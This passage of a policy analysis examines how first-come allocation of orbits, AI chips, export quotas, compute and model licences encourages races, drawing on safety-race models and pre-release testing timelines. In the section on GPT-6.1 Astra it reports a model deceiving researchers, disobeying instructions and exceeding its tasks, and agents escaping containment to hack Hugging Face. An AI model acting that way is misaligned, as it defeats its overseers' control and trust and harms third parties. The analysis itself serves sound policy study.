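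Smith reports that the FCC held that effects on the environment and astronomy were outside its jurisdiction. The astronomers had asked it to consider these effects because no other licensing agency does. The *Petition to Initiate Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement on Orbital Data Center Applications* (2026), filed by three advocacy groups in July, had asked the FCC for a single environmental review of all orbital data centre applications, but the FCC granted the approval without one. Other agencies may eventually fill part of the gap. In March, the Commerce Department proposed a certification process for new kinds of space activity, but it is voluntary, and Congress has not passed a law giving any agency clear authority.

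The FCC's decision in practice allocates room in orbit, although the agency mainly considers radio use and debris. The conditions SpaceX must meet do not cover the AI models its satellites would run, just as a utility's conditions do not cover the models a data centre runs.

### Rival fleets and the best sunlight

Several other American companies have applied for computing fleets since January. Shi and Christensen list 88,000 satellites for Starcloud, 51,600 for Blue Origin and 20,000 for Cowboy Space. Together with Starmind, these come to about 1.16 million satellites. As of late November, the FCC had approved only SpaceX's application and was still reviewing the others. The other applicants have also generally asked for waivers and quick decisions, and some hope to begin launching as early as 2027. Starcloud had launched a single demonstration satellite by May, and Blue Origin had never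 operated a satellite of its own.

An early filing brings little priority outside a processing round, so companies may have applied quickly for other reasons. A large application can help attract investors, and Starcloud had raised $170 million at a valuation of $1.1 billion by May. SpaceX featured its computing satellites prominently in its share offering in June. This fundraising fits a motive that Falle and colleagues suggested for paper satellites, but it does not show that any of these plans is insincere.

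Sunlight may be the scarcer resource. Many of the companies want dawn-dusk orbits, which follow the line between day and night and so keep satellites' solar panels almost always lit. Starcloud plans to use them between 600 and 850 kilometres up, Cowboy Space between 700 and 1,000, and Google and its partner Planet at about 650. China's planned fleets also include such orbits. SpaceX's March layout put about half a million satellites in sun-synchronous orbits, the wider group that includes dawn-dusk orbits.

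No regulator shares out these positions. SpaceX says it claims no exclusive right to them, and Blue Origin asked the FCC to write that into the licence. But every later operator will have to steer around the satellites of whoever launches first. In this respect the best orbits resemble a fishery without quotas, because the advantage goes to the company that gets satellites there first. If computing in orbit turns out to be profitable, this could create a stronger race to deploy than any deadline in the licence, and each company would have reason to launch before it had worked out how to bring its satellites down.

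## Chips and computing time

An AI developer that has secured power still needs chips. Most developers buy them or rent time on them under commercial contracts. Governments restrict where the most powerful chips may go, mainly by requiring export licences. Researchers who cannot afford to buy or rent can apply for time on publicly funded machines.

### Contracts and prepayment

Nvidia designs most of the chips that train frontier models and pays the Taiwanese foundry TSMC to make them. It buys fast memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. These suppliers need years to add capacity, so Nvidia commits to purchases early. By October 2025 it had promised its suppliers about $50 billion, and SK Hynix had already sold all the memory it expected to make in 2026. Rival chip designers that order later can buy only the remaining capacity.

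Chip rental works similarly. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, told investors in 2025 that its customers typically sign for two to five years, pay 15 to 25 per cent in advance, and owe the rest whether or not they use the chips. Lenders will accept such a contract as security for loans to buy new chips.

Suppose a cloud company has 10,000 chips. One developer offers to rent them all for three years at $2 per chip per hour, a contract worth about $526 million, and to pay a fifth of it upfront. A safety laboratory offers $4 per chip per hour for 500 of them for three months. The cloud company will probably choose the developer, because the laboratory's contract is worth only $4.4 million and the company would still have to find customers for the other 9,500 chips.

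Nvidia also considers whether a customer is ready to use the chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in February 2024 that the company tried to allocate chips fairly and saw no point in sending them to unfinished data centres. This resembles the readiness tests that grid operators now use, but outsiders cannot check how Nvidia applies its own.

Reserved chip time can also push developers to start training runs early. A team that has booked 10,000 chips at $2 an hour pays $480,000 a day from the start date, so an extra week of checking the training data costs about $3.4 million. The team can reduce the loss by using the chips for something else, such as testing an earlier model. Nobody appears to have measured how often developers start early for this reason.

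### Chips waiting for power

Some chips have sat idle because their owners had nowhere to plug them in. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in a podcast in late 2025 that the company was short of powered buildings rather than chips, and that it could have chips in storage as a result, though he gave no number. MIT Technology Review reported in 2025 that Chinese media estimated up to 80 per cent of the country's newly built computing capacity was unused, but the main cause there seems to have been that investors built more than customers wanted.

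Chips waiting for electricity are not quite a case of warehousing, because their owner is committed to using them. They are also expensive to hold. If a $30,000 chip lasts five years, it loses about $6,000 in value a year, so leaving 10,000 of them idle for six months costs $30 million. A spectrum licence costs little to hold and can gain value, as Straight Path's did. Hoarding chips therefore makes sense mainly for a company that expects to have trouble buying them later, or that gains when its rivals can't get them.

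Reserving chips costs less than owning them. In October 2025 OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix, and the companies said OpenAI's projects could need up to 900,000 memory wafers a month, a large part of the world's output. Like a paper satellite, the plan may never be carried out in full. But a memory maker can sell to somebody else if the customer does not place its orders, whereas a satellite operator has to negotiate with an earlier filer for as long as the filing lasts.

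### A quota for each country

The American AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the most ambitious attempt to ration AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, issued it a week before President Biden left office. The United States and 18 allies kept almost unrestricted access. China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo remained largely shut out. Every other country, including some NATO members, got a quota, as the law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) explains.

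Between 2025 and 2027, each country in this middle group could receive chips with a combined "total processing performance" (a measure of computing speed) of 790 million. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) put this at about 50,000 advanced chips. A government that aligned its export controls and security rules with America's could get twice as many.

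The rule, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), made the quota work much like a queue. BIS would presume approval until the chips it had licensed for a country reached the cap, and would then refuse further applications. Suppose BIS had licensed all but 5,000 of the chips in a country's quota, and two companies each wanted 5,000. The first to get a licence would use up the quota, however useful the other company's project was.

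An applicant had to submit a purchase order, and BIS would generally license no more than the order covered. This made speculative claims harder than at the ITU, but the order could be conditional on approval, so a buyer with a cooperative seller risked little. The cap counted licences rather than deliveries, so a company could use up part of the quota before any chips arrived. BIS planned to publish a running total for each country, which would help buyers plan but also let them see when they needed to apply quickly.

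The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* criticised giving India and the Solomon Islands the same cap. Most of the Solomon Islands' cap would have gone unused, and the rule did not let the country sell the remainder to India.

Some buyers could avoid the country caps. The table converts the limits into Nvidia H100s, a chip many developers used at the time.

| Route | Who could use it | Limit | Counts towards the country cap? |
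|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licence | Any buyer in a middle-group country | About 50,000 chips for the whole country | Yes |
| Small orders | One company and its subsidiaries | About 1,700 chips a year, with no licence | No |
| National authorisation | An approved company, for one country | About 40,000 chips in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027 | No |
| Universal authorisation | An approved company from the United States or an ally | A quarter of its computing power outside the allied group, and 7 per cent in any one country there | No |

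The national authorisations resembled the individual quotas that ended the race for sablefish. Each company had its own allowance, which grew every quarter until 2027, so it gained nothing by buying before its rivals. Companies did have to qualify, through what Gibson Dunn describes as an intensive application covering ownership, staff, suppliers and physical security. BIS set the allowances about a year behind its estimate of the cluster size needed to train the most advanced models.

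The location limits worked differently because they were percentages. A company with a universal authorisation that had reached the 7 per cent limit in Brazil would have had to add about 143,000 chips worldwide to install another 10,000 there. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. Gibson Dunn found no precedent for such limits in American export rules. The limits favoured companies that were already large, and the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis concluded in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (2025) that the rule arguably made foreign expansion simpler for Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

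The quotas never took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the new administration announced that it would rescind the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). Chip companies and partner governments had protested. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, called the rule a "technocratic tour de force" but expressed concern about the damage to allies.

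### Buying before a control takes effect

Companies had 120 days to prepare for the Diffusion Rule, which might have been long enough to stockpile chips. BIS tried to prevent this by announcing that exports from 1 January, before the rule came out, would count against the caps (*Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025). A country would therefore gain little by importing early, but a company could still gain by buying before others used up the country's quota. Some early purchases might also have escaped the count, because the rule's text counted only licensed chips, and buyers in many capped countries, such as Poland, did not need a licence until May.

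Nvidia's accounts show no obvious rush. Its data-centre revenue was $39.1 billion in the quarter from late January to late April 2025, up 10 per cent from the previous quarter, after growth of 16 or 17 per cent in each of the two quarters before that. But Nvidia was selling nearly everything it could make, so we cannot tell from its total revenue whether buyers in capped countries got chips that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Many buyers may also have expected the new administration to drop the rule.

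The evidence is stronger for controls aimed at China. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Chinese internet companies had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, including about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year, because they feared new restrictions. The United States restricted the A800 in October. In 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese companies were stockpiling Samsung's fast memory. It also reported that China accounted for about 30 per cent of Samsung's revenue from this memory in the first half of the year. The United States restricted those sales in December.

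The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, is the best-documented case. The Information reported that Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025. On 9 April the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell them. In its fiscal quarter ending in late April, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s, could not ship another $2.5 billion, and took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it could no longer sell. Its total revenue from China that quarter was $5.5 billion, compared with $2.5 billion a year earlier, even though H20 sales stopped more than two weeks before the quarter ended.

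Each case has another possible explanation. Chinese demand for H20s also rose because the developer DeepSeek had released a popular model in January 2025, and demand for AI chips was growing almost everywhere. Together, the reports make it very likely that buyers bring purchases forward when they expect a control, but they do not show by how much.

A government can shorten the window between announcing a rule and enforcing it. BIS filed its latest rule for public inspection on 16 November 2026 and put it into force three days later, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Only shipments already on their way got another 30 days. The firm notes that the industry had expected some of the changes, so a few buyers may have acted earlier.

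Short notice is also disruptive. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), an online news summary, reports that the analysts counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers delayed or cancelled after the rule.

### Export licences in 2026

American policy on chip exports to China loosened before it tightened again. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, and began to judge applications case by case. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the number American customers have received.

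Exporters must also certify that the sales will not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from American customers. An American buyer therefore comes ahead of a Chinese one even if it orders later. Because the limit applies to shipments rather than licences, an unused licence does not shut out other buyers, whereas it could have under the Diffusion Rule.

By July BIS had licensed more Chinese buyers, but deliveries were still negligible (Li 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, after the Chinese government approved imports case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James 2026) reports that each company's American allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. That maximum allowance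 is about twice what the Diffusion Rule would have given an entire middle-group country.

Three people told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the licensing office, BIS, had pushed staff to speed up H200 approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). The drug studies give some reason to worry about hurried reviews, although it is not known whether BIS missed anything.

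Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping US-approved AI chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion of them in the quarter (AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)). Nvidia also left Chinese data-centre sales out of its forecast (Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026)).

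The November rule deals mainly with rented chips. Exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide computing equivalent to about 760 H100s or more to companies based in China or another embargoed country. The rule also requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American companies. It formally rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule and does not bring back the country caps.

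Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". A Chinese developer that rents chips in Malaysia, for example, has a reason to finish its training before that date. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to move training home and use foreign data centres to run finished models.

Washington has also used export licences to bargain for investment. Licences for chips sold to the United Arab Emirates required the country to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for each dollar it spent on its own, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. This condition favours rich buyers rather than early ones.

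### Computing time by merit

Most public programmes allocate computing time by inviting proposals and judging them on merit. The main American programme is a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation launched in January 2024 with other agencies and companies. EuroHPC, a joint venture of the European Union and participating countries, runs a network of supercomputers. Britain's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge.

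| Programme | How it chooses | Usual time limit | Provision for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot | Reviewers weigh the topic, the need for computing and the team's readiness | Up to 12 months | A priority topic in the first call, with no fixed share |
| EuroHPC, large industrial requests | Expert review after regular cut-off dates | Up to 12 months | No reserved share |
| EuroHPC, small industrial requests | First come, first served, after basic checks | Up to 3 months | No reserved share |
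| UK AI Research Resource | Calls for proposals, with a lighter process for small requests | 3 to 6 months | Priority access promised to the government's AI Safety Institute |

EuroHPC's queue for small requests is a sensible exception. Reviewing a small request could take experts more effort than the computing time is worth, and each user takes too little to shut out the rest. The queue would work less well if demand far exceeded supply, because the time would then go to whoever applied fastest.

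Large programmes generally receive requests for more time than they have, so some supercomputing centres take back unused time. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, a project in the Energy Department's INCITE programme that has used less than a tenth of its annual time by 1 May can lose up to 30 per cent of the remainder. If it is still below a tenth on 1 September, it can lose up to three-quarters. This frees time for others, but it also gives teams a reason to run calculations they do not much need, much as government agencies make low-priority purchases with money that is about to expire. Taking back part of the time at each date probably puts less pressure on teams than taking all of it at a single deadline.

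Public machines are too small to affect the race between frontier developers. Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips, about a twentieth of the number xAI installed in Memphis in 2024. Public machines matter more to outside researchers who study safety and cannot outbid a large company. Britain has gone furthest in setting computing aside for these researchers. In 2025 its AI Security Institute offered them up to £5 million of Amazon cloud credits alongside grants for work on AI alignment.

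A company can promise a reserved share too, but outsiders may be unable to check whether it keeps the promise. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the control of highly capable AI. In May 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded the team, Fortune reported that the team had never received close to that amount and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests. Fortune cited people familiar with the team.

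### The case for the market

Many economists would leave the allocation of chips to prices. A company with idle chips can rent them out, and high prices encourage manufacturers to expand. The rent for an H100 fell from as much as $8 an hour in 2023 to around $2 by late 2024 as supply grew, so anyone who had hoarded them lost money. Officials rarely know who would make the best use of a chip, and the equal caps for India and the Solomon Islands suggest that quotas can match demand very poorly.

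Critics also argue that a quota mainly makes buyers race to stockpile before it takes effect. The Chinese purchases partly support this. But stockpiled chips wear out and fall behind newer ones, while a control can last for years, so early buying delays the control's effect more than it prevents it. A sudden control can also catch buyers before they finish stockpiling, as happened with the H20 orders that Nvidia could not fill.

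The stronger objection to relying on prices is that the highest bidder may not be the most careful. Suppose two developers want the same chips to train similar models, each of which would earn $50 million a month. One plans to release its model immediately and the other to test its model for three months first. The first can afford to bid up to $150 million more because it will start earning three months sooner, and it need not account for any harm to other people in its bid.

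Quotas do not solve this problem either. None of the American limits depended on how thoroughly a buyer tested its models, although the Diffusion Rule required authorised companies to protect their chips and models from theft. A quota that many companies share can even create another race, which would restart each time the government renewed the quota.

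## Licences and approvals for frontier models

A developer with enough power and chips may also need a government's permission to release its model. Several bills in the US Congress would let federal agencies review frontier models, block them or pause their development. Each way of granting permission would reward haste differently, and developers already feel pressure to outpace one another.

### A model of the safety race

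*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model that several later ones build on. Teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended, so if the winner chose 0.6, there is a 40 per cent chance of disaster.

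A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival wins and its AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures how much the team minds losing. The team does not care who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8 and team B has 0.5, both teams know this, and e is 0.5. If A chooses a safety of 0.6, its score is 0.2, and B can win only with a safety below 0.3. Winning would then be worth less than 0.3 to B, because it would probably cause a disaster. Letting A win is worth 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, so B has no reason to try to win. If A chose 0.7, B could win with a safety just under 0.4, which is worth more than the 0.35 it would get by letting A win. A therefore chooses 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40 per cent.

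In general, when teams know each other's capabilities,

winner's safety = lead / e

where the lead is the gap in capability between the best team and the next, and safety cannot exceed 1. If B's capability were 0.75, A's lead would be only 0.05 and the chance of disaster would be 90 per cent. If the lead stayed at 0.3 but e rose to 1, the chance would be 70 per cent. A licence that shut the losing team out of the market would raise e.

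### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues assume that capabilities are spread evenly at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, skill counts for more than cutting corners. If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, they all choose the same safety, and

chance of disaster = 1 − μ / (e × n)

where n is the number of teams. If μ is at least e × n, every team chooses complete safety.

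Extra teams add danger because a team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins. A small cut in safety improves a team's odds of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has, but one of five equal teams wins only a fifth of the time, so it is less likely to suffer the consequences than one of two.

The table applies the paper's formulas with μ set to 1.

| Teams | e | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
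|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row, disaster is least likely when the teams know no one's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues call the effect of knowing more an information hazard. Adding teams can also reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. With μ at 4 and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7 per cent for two teams and 4.0 per cent for five, because only weak teams take risks in that case and a weak team seldom beats four others.

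### What later models change

In the original model, the team with the best score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. A team whose score is 0.3 higher wins 57 per cent of the time when the paper's measure of how decisive a lead is equals 1, and 95 per cent of the time when it equals 10. Teams cut safety if they learn they are close, and take more care if they learn they are far apart. The extra care outweighs the cuts unless small leads decide the race, so public knowledge of capabilities is usually safer than private knowledge. A licence that goes to whoever applies first makes small leads decisive, and the model predicts more danger in such races.

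Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of rival states, as finding that a larger lead reduces risk when the states are not very hostile but increases it when they are.

Companies might also slow down without being told to. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. If AI gets ahead of safety research, a disaster becomes possible that would end both firms' profits. Both firms race if the risk is low, and the leader waits for safety research to catch up if it is high. At intermediate levels, either can happen. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new AI models for a time before releasing them, because a firm can build a large lead before its rival responds. Disclosure therefore helps in this analysis, contrary to the original warning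 about information.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much a common speed limit could reduce the risk of catastrophe from AI. In the model, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If all three had to follow the limit on research that was best for them jointly, the same progress would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 4.1 per cent. If they instead had to spend a quarter of their computing power on safety but could still race, it would fall only to 53.6 per cent. If just one company slowed down, its rivals would only partly match it.

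Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that racing companies would use half their computing power for research. The model therefore shows what follows if companies race this hard, but it is not evidence that they do.

Gan applies the result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In the model, the accord could make each company's work safer without slowing any of them down.

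### People in a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested some of these ideas with 338 participants, who played in pairs and chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Unsafe development moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of one and gave a higher immediate payoff, but it raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying the race. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

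The researchers had predicted that players facing a higher risk would be more careful, but they found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 per cent groups. The rival's behaviour mattered more, as a player's odds of choosing unsafe development were roughly 1.8 to 1.9 times as high after the rival had made an unsafe choice. Players who were behind also took more risks, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

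The researchers looked for these patterns after their main predictions had failed, so the evidence is only suggestive. The game also assumes, following *To regulate or not* (2019), that careless developers endanger only themselves. An AI company's mistakes can hurt outsiders, so it has less reason to be careful than the players had.

### How long developers test their models

The best-known evidence that AI companies cut testing to move faster is a Financial Times report from April 2025, which drew on eight people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Testers of GPT-4 had six months, but some testers of newer models got only days, and one called the change reckless (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*). Sources attributed the hurry to OpenAI's wish to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI (The Decoder, *Security testing under pressure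 as OpenAI accelerates AI development*).

Published records are more mixed. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen used an AI model to collect what companies and testers had disclosed, then checked some of the entries. The table shows most of the entries since 2025. METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio are independent organisations that test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour.

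| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks by METR's account |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
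| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

OpenAI gave METR six to twelve days with the o1 models in 2024, seven days with GPT-4.5, and two to three weeks with the later OpenAI models in the table. The British institute's time with Anthropic's models fell from eight days to three working days within three months. But the entries cover different testers and tasks, and many companies disclose nothing. The table also omits the companies' own testing, which may have grown. Developers now release models more often, so each may differ less from the last and need less checking.

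Nearly all these periods are short by the EU's standard. Under its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of the most serious risks. METR received GPT-5 about 20 business days before its release but spent only three weeks evaluating it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that outsiders have rarely had access more than a few weeks before launch.

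Apollo received two versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in late January 2026 but gave no formal assessment, because it would have needed much more time to develop its experiments. Anthropic released the model on 5 February anyway. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that testers with more time can design tests for the particular model and rerun them, so they are less likely to miss a dangerous ability. The paper also acknowledges that longer access can interfere with a release schedule.

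Some AI companies' policies have explicitly allowed them to change their safeguards in response to rivals. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor had reached, or was about to reach, the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, to announce the adjustment and to remain more protective than the rival.

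Such clauses show that the companies expected competition to affect their safety decisions, but not that either had used one. They also resemble the process Armstrong and colleagues describe, in which each team reduces its safety a little in response to the others. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic weakened its policy in February 2026 under competitive pressure. The report is from a minor news site, so it is weak evidence of the company's motive.

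### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence on the other side. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the decision on 28 September 2026, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that in internal tests the model disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

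So a leading developer can hold back a finished model at the height of a race. OpenAI may have lost fairly little by doing so, though, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, and still had new products to sell. By mid-November the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, second among all models.

OpenAI also had unusual reasons for caution. More than a thousand of its AI agents had recently escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). There was also no licence at stake. If the first company to release a model of that standard had won one, OpenAI would have had far more to lose by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra.

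### Exempting models released before a date

Governments often exempt existing products from a new rule, which rewards companies for releasing before the rule takes effect. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, for example, began on 2 August 2025, but Article 111 gives developers of models already on the market by then two extra years to comply, until 2 August 2027.

Developers do not seem to have rushed to release models before 2 August 2025, although the EU AI Act gave general-purpose models already on the market by then two more years to comply. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August and OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, and either could probably have launched a week earlier if it had badly wanted the extra time. But the extension was of little use to them because both had agreed to follow the EU's code of practice. Anthropic may not have needed to hurry anyway, since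 the European Commission's guidelines treat later work on the same large training run as part of the same model, and Opus 4.1, an update of a model from May, could arguably keep the earlier date. Two releases are too few to settle whether such deadlines cause races, and a stricter rule might have produced more haste.

The guidelines also let a developer keep improving an exempt model for two years, which creates an incentive to build on an old training run when a new one might be safer.

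A pause with a known starting date could set off a similar rush. On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). The bill would permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity (*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sanders's office). It would also pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Companies that broke the law would face the "corporate death penalty", and individuals up to 20 years in prison. According to Axios, it was unclear how much support the bill would attract, and it had not become law by early December.

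If Congress seemed likely to pass the bill, developers would have a reason to finish large training runs before the pause began, much as Chinese companies bought chips before export controls took effect. Finishing early would protect them less than the EU's exemption does, because the agency would monitor models at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities.

The end of the pause could start another race. Developers would have had months to prepare, and if the agency reviewed applications in order of arrival, they would probably all apply on the first day. Governments submitted filings for 38 satellite networks to the ITU the day after its 2019 conference closed, and AI companies would have more money at stake.

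### A limited number of licences

Suppose five companies want to build frontier models, and a government will license only the first three whose models pass a basic test. The two strongest developers may feel sure of a licence and have little reason to hurry. The third and fourth may be only weeks apart, so skipping a month of tests could secure either of them a licence worth years of revenue. For them, both the added chance of winning, Δp, and the value of the licence, V, would be high.

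Armstrong and colleagues' model roughly illustrates the two opposing effects of a cap. With five teams, no information about capabilities and e, which measures how bad losing is, at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. A cap makes losing worse because losers can no longer compete. If that raises e to 1 while five teams are still competing for licences, the chance rises to 80 per cent. Once only three teams remain and e returns to 0.5, it drops to 33 per cent. A cap could therefore make the industry more dangerous while companies compete for licences and safer afterwards. The model has a single winner, so these figures illustrate the direction of the effects but not their size.

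A cap also encourages warehousing. A company might apply with an unfinished model to hold its place, or keep an unused licence to shut out a competitor. The government could require licence holders to release something by a deadline, but that would start a race to deploy.

### A fixed time for review

A deadline for reviewers protects developers from endless delay but can rush the reviewers, as the FDA's experience with drug reviews suggests. If a missed deadline means automatic approval, developers gain by submitting only what is needed to start the review period and by answering questions slowly, whereas automatic refusal gives them a reason to be thorough.

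This choice could matter for a draft Senate bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If the government had only a few weeks to block a model, it would need to find a fault in that time, and the testing periods above suggest that could be hard.

Some proposals set a minimum wait instead. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that developers should have to wait before using a new version of a model inside the company for anything but safety testing. The wait would be ten days at first and might rise to 90, and it would begin when the developer filed a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, with an auditor. Because every developer would have to wait, none could get ahead by skipping tests during that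 time, but one that wanted to test for longer would still lose time.

Because the hash identifies a finished set of weights, a developer could not file for a model that did not exist. That makes a hash a better claim than an ITU filing, which can be made before the satellite exists. But if the wait also stopped further training, developers would submit fewer versions for testing, so annawang would let training continue.

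Auditing developers at regular intervals avoids tying reviews to releases. The Great American AI Act, a House bill, would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A developer would gain nothing by hurrying to an audit, but it could release a model just after one and sell it for almost six months before the next audit. OpenAI released three models in September 2026 alone.

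Powers that apply after release create no queue, so companies would not need to race for permission. For example, Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. But a shutdown order has the same limits as a correction made after release.

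### Queues for scarce evaluators

If the law required an outside evaluation before every release, the number of qualified evaluators would limit the number of releases. Suppose there were three, each testing one model every four weeks. They could test 39 models a year. If developers submitted 50, 11 would be waiting at the end of the year, and a new applicant would wait almost 15 weeks before its evaluation began. For a model that would earn $50 million a month, that delay would cost its developer about $170 million.

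A developer would therefore reserve a place long before its model was ready, and might reserve several. When its turn came, it would submit whatever version it had. Even without a queue, some testing is already done on early versions. METR tested an early version of GPT-4.5, and OpenAI says in its account of external testing that it gives testers early versions of its models. An early version can show what a model will be able to do, but later training can change how the model behaves.

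A first-come queue would also penalise a developer that found a fault and stopped to repair it. If a withdrawn model went to the back, OpenAI's decision to withdraw GPT-6.1 Astra would have added months to its wait. Developers would be tempted to leave a faulty model in the queue and hope the evaluator missed the problem.

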